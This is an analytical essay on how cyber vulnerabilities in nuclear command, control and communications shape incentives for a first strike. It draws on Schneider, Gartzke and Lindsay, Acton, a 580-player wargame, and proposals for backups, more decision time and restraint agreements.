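The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state might attack to prevent a rival from gaining the ability to disarm it, even if that ability is technically infeasible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes a similar point about a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. In both cases, the state would be attacking to prevent a future danger, so it need not believe that a strike against it is imminent.

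### The price of depending on computers

Digital networks can increase the incentive to strike first, because they make a force more effective when it attacks and more helpless when it loses them. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. In a 2016 report for CNAS, an American defence think tank, she warned that the United States was moving from forces that computers improved to forces that could not fight well without them. She said the country might then have to either absorb a crippling first strike or strike first to protect its digital advantage.

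Schneider later wrote in a journal article that this danger arises only when a force depends heavily on the new technology and its enemies can exploit the technology's weaknesses. Greater centralisation and dependence on data make both conditions more likely. An army that can switch to radios and paper therefore has less reason to strike first than one with better computers and no practice at working without them.

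The paradox is particularly relevant to Taiwan. As an article in War on the Rocks points out, China is close to the island, while the United States would have to activate long and complicated supply lines. American commanders who expected a cyber attack on those lines would have a reason to act early, and so would Chinese commanders who expected the Americans to do so.

Schneider (2026) extends the argument to nuclear forces, where states have bought digital equipment while also developing ways to attack it. The incentives are less clear here because a government that doubts its own nuclear command may fear losing its weapons if it is struck, but may also find striking first less attractive because the weapons might not work.

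### An advantage that has to stay secret

A nuclear state can show its weapons to its enemies without losing much, because they can do little to stop those weapons. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square, and both superpowers let satellites photograph their bases. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness helped keep the peace because each side could see roughly how much damage a war would do, and so had less reason to fight over who was stronger.

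A state that tries to frighten an enemy by revealing its cyber access to the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) gives the enemy a chance to remove that access. The attacker therefore keeps quiet, and the victim goes on believing that its deterrent works. In a crisis, the attacker refuses to back down because it knows it has an advantage. The victim, unaware of that advantage, also refuses, though it might have accepted a compromise had it known.

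Gartzke and Lindsay set out what could happen, depending on whether the intrusion is real and whether the victim finds and fixes it.

| What the victim finds | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works | High risk of war |
| An intrusion it can't fix | The rival can bluff, or the victim may fire before it loses its weapons | The attacker can extract concessions, or the victim may fire before it loses its weapons |
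| An intrusion it thinks it has fixed | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Most earlier writers worried that a frightened victim would use its weapons while it still could. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, since a victim that learns of its weakness might choose to compromise. They think the risk is highest between a strong state and a much weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state can probably break into the weaker state's nuclear command system, the weaker state may not notice, and its small arsenal makes a disarming strike look possible.

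The attacker's confidence could be misplaced too, if its code no longer matches the target's equipment. Both sides might then enter a crisis believing they have the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is theoretical, and they don't claim to have found a crisis that went this way. But it identifies a real difference between cyber weapons and bombers or missiles, which a government can display as a warning and still use later.

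### Systems that serve nuclear and conventional forces

An attacker may threaten a nuclear arsenal without meaning to, because some satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack these satellites to get its conventional missiles through, which would also leave Washington less able to detect a nuclear attack.

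Strategists call this sharing entanglement. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways it could lead to nuclear war. The victim of an attack might fear losing its nuclear forces and use them early. It might also mistake the attack for the opening of a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. The third mechanism is the "damage-limitation window". A state that hopes to reduce the damage from a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting enemy missiles needs working sensors. If it is losing those sensors, it may feel it has to act before the chance disappears.

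Cyber attacks make these problems harder, because an implant in a shared network could be meant to spy on conventional forces or to block a nuclear order. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines how attacks on shared systems during a conventional war could degrade nuclear command even if the attacker did not intend this.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject much of this reasoning. They call the "use it or lose it" logic false and point out that states have often used weapons capable of both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war. A state that fears for its arsenal still has a strong reason not to fire, because firing would bring the retaliation it most wants to avoid.

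Recent events partly support Kroenig and Massa. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 Ukraine destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers on their airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Russia had no reason to think that a nuclear strike would follow. The same damage during a war with the United States would have been much more alarming. Kroenig and Massa's evidence makes automatic escalation unlikely, but a war in which major nuclear powers were disabling each other's sensors would have no close precedent.

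### A wargame with 580 players

Researchers can't observe such crises, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame as an experiment. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, mostly of four to six people, and each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

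The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit against the enemy's NC3, some a vulnerability in their own, some both and some neither. The exploit had a high chance of success and would stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability was described in almost the same words, but it let the enemy do this to the team. Real capabilities are unlikely to be this effective, but the researchers wanted a strong case so that finding no effect would be informative.

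| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9 percent did in the second, and none of them did so because they feared being hacked. Teams with only a vulnerability were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more careful, and some doubted that their own weapons would work.

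Having an exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 19 combined the exploit with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned no hacking. Players often considered the exploit less likely to provoke escalation because it was covert. More than 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, although nothing in their instructions suggested that it existed.

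In terms of the inequality, the players responded strongly to a better F and hardly at all to a worse S. This is evidence that overconfidence is a danger, and it counts against the simple idea that frightened states lash out. The nuclear results are based on few teams, however. About 115 teams were split into four groups, so 21 percent is probably only half a dozen teams.

Some of the vulnerable teams also responded by delegating the decision to fire to lower commanders or proposing to make it automatic. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy used nuclear weapons or successfully attacked the team's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Such a rule might deter a hacker who knew about it, but a computer fault mistaken for an attack could then start a nuclear war.

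The game could not test the situation that most worries Gartzke and Lindsay, in which a side does not know it is vulnerable, because every vulnerable team knew about its weakness. No opponent responded either, so the players never saw the consequences of their plans. About 71 percent of the players were American, and only about one in six called themselves nuclear experts. A president with real cities at stake might be more cautious than a volunteer in a three-hour game, or might have advisers who were as confident in a secret weapon as the players were.

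### Evidence of restraint

States have hacked each other for decades without starting a war over it. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) reports that Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore studied the consequences of cyber operations and found little blowback. Buchanan was not persuaded, at least by the version of the argument that Rovner published for a general audience. But Schneider and colleagues review case studies, experiments and earlier wargames that also found little or no sign of cyber operations making crises more violent. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* likewise describes cyber conflict as not yet having escalated out of cyberspace.

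A cyberattack can replace a more destructive attack. In 2019 the United States attacked Iran's missile-launch computers instead of bombing Iran, and Iran did not respond by going to war.

This record is reassuring about espionage and limited sabotage, which make up most of it. It is much weaker evidence about hacking a nuclear command system during an invasion, because there is no public case of that. States may also have been restrained because they didn't believe a cyber attack could do much. If leaders come to believe otherwise because of AI, they may behave differently.

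RAND has been exploring how American officials might react to AI crises in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. In each one, players discuss a crisis under a simulated national security adviser, as *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains. In the exercise Cyber Surprise (March 2026), China had the lead in AI cyber capability, whereas American writing about a splendid first cyber strike usually puts the United States in the lead. In another exercise, Two Moonshots, players who believed that the first country to reach advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Their reaction resembles the boldness of the teams with an exploit, although they were competing over a technology and not deciding whether to attack.

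An active opponent could make such games more realistic. In a July 2026 exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

### Backups and time to decide

The simplest way to reduce the incentive to strike first is to make a first strike less useful. In the earlier example, if backups cut the harm of being struck first from 100 to 50, the threshold for striking rises from 20 percent to 40 percent. The enemy's threshold rises as well, because its first strike would achieve less.

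Gartzke and Lindsay recommend using several communication paths, isolating the most important systems and varying the equipment, so that one flaw can't disable everything. Old technology can also help. Russia reportedly still used punch cards, which are hard to hack from abroad, in parts of its nuclear command in the early 2000s. The United States has instead been replacing analogue equipment with digital, in a modernisation programme worth more than $77 billion. Schneider and colleagues accept that the United States can't avoid digital equipment altogether, but urge it to spread functions across many nodes instead of relying on a few hubs.

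A backup deters an attack only if the enemy knows it exists, but describing it in detail shows the enemy where to look. A government could reveal that it has several independent links and show its forces practising without the main network, while keeping the routes and equipment secret. Even then, some real leaders may underestimate the enemy's backups, since players in the wargame also trusted exploits that nobody had given them.

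More time to decide would help leaders recognize false alarms. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an enemy is about to attack. A warning system detects 99 percent of real preparations but raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when no attack is being prepared. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 9 percent. This is enough to justify striking first if the threshold is 5 percent, but not if it is 20 percent. If leaders have time for a second, independent check of the same quality and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. If the second check also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 91 percent.

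Leaders with submarines at sea can wait for a second warning system to check a report of an attack, because they can still retaliate afterwards. Leaders who rely on missiles in fixed silos may plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive, which leaves them minutes to decide. Moving weapons to submarines or mobile launchers would give them more time, but it is expensive and takes years. The second check is much less reliable if an intruder could have tampered with both warning systems. Keeping the two systems on separate networks with different equipment is therefore as important as having more time.

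States could also reduce the danger Acton describes by separating their nuclear communications from their conventional ones, so that an enemy could attack conventional networks without touching nuclear ones. But building two sets of satellites and radars costs far more than sharing one, and armed forces may like the protection that sharing gives their conventional systems.

### Agreeing to leave nuclear command alone

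Rivals could promise not to hack each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. If both complied, both would benefit, since each could trust its deterrent and would have less reason to automate it. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that such a promise would last, because the attacks depend on deception and nobody could monitor them reliably. Each side would also want access to the other's systems in case deterrence failed and it had to limit the damage.

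A ban on placing implants for attack in nuclear command networks would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but an implant may be a few lines of code among millions. A state would have to search its networks perfectly to prove that its rival had placed nothing in them. If it let the rival's inspectors help, it would have to show them how its nuclear command works, which is what a hacker most wants to know. Even a discovered implant might not prove a violation, since it could be there only to spy. A ban on all access would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would have to give up a valuable source of warning about the other side's plans.

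In the wargame, at least four-fifths of the teams with an exploit used it when the crisis grew serious, including most of those that knew they were vulnerable to the same attack. Schneider and colleagues conclude that governments may have to restrain themselves without a real way to check whether their enemies are doing the same.

A narrower agreement might be easier. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment can't be verified either, but each country has a reason to keep it whatever the other does, because an automatic system that fires by mistake endangers the country that owns it. Governments also have some reason of their own not to hack an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Disabling it may leave nobody able to order a ceasefire, and a commander who has lost contact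 may be following orders written in case the country was destroyed.

The United States and China could also discuss this in their official talks on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024. Both governments said at the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026 that they would reopen the talks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The talks could at least establish which systems each side considers part of its nuclear command. Otherwise, an attacker might unknowingly break a promise not to attack them. But publishing a list would show hackers what to target, so each side would probably name only broad categories and stay vague about systems shared with conventional forces.
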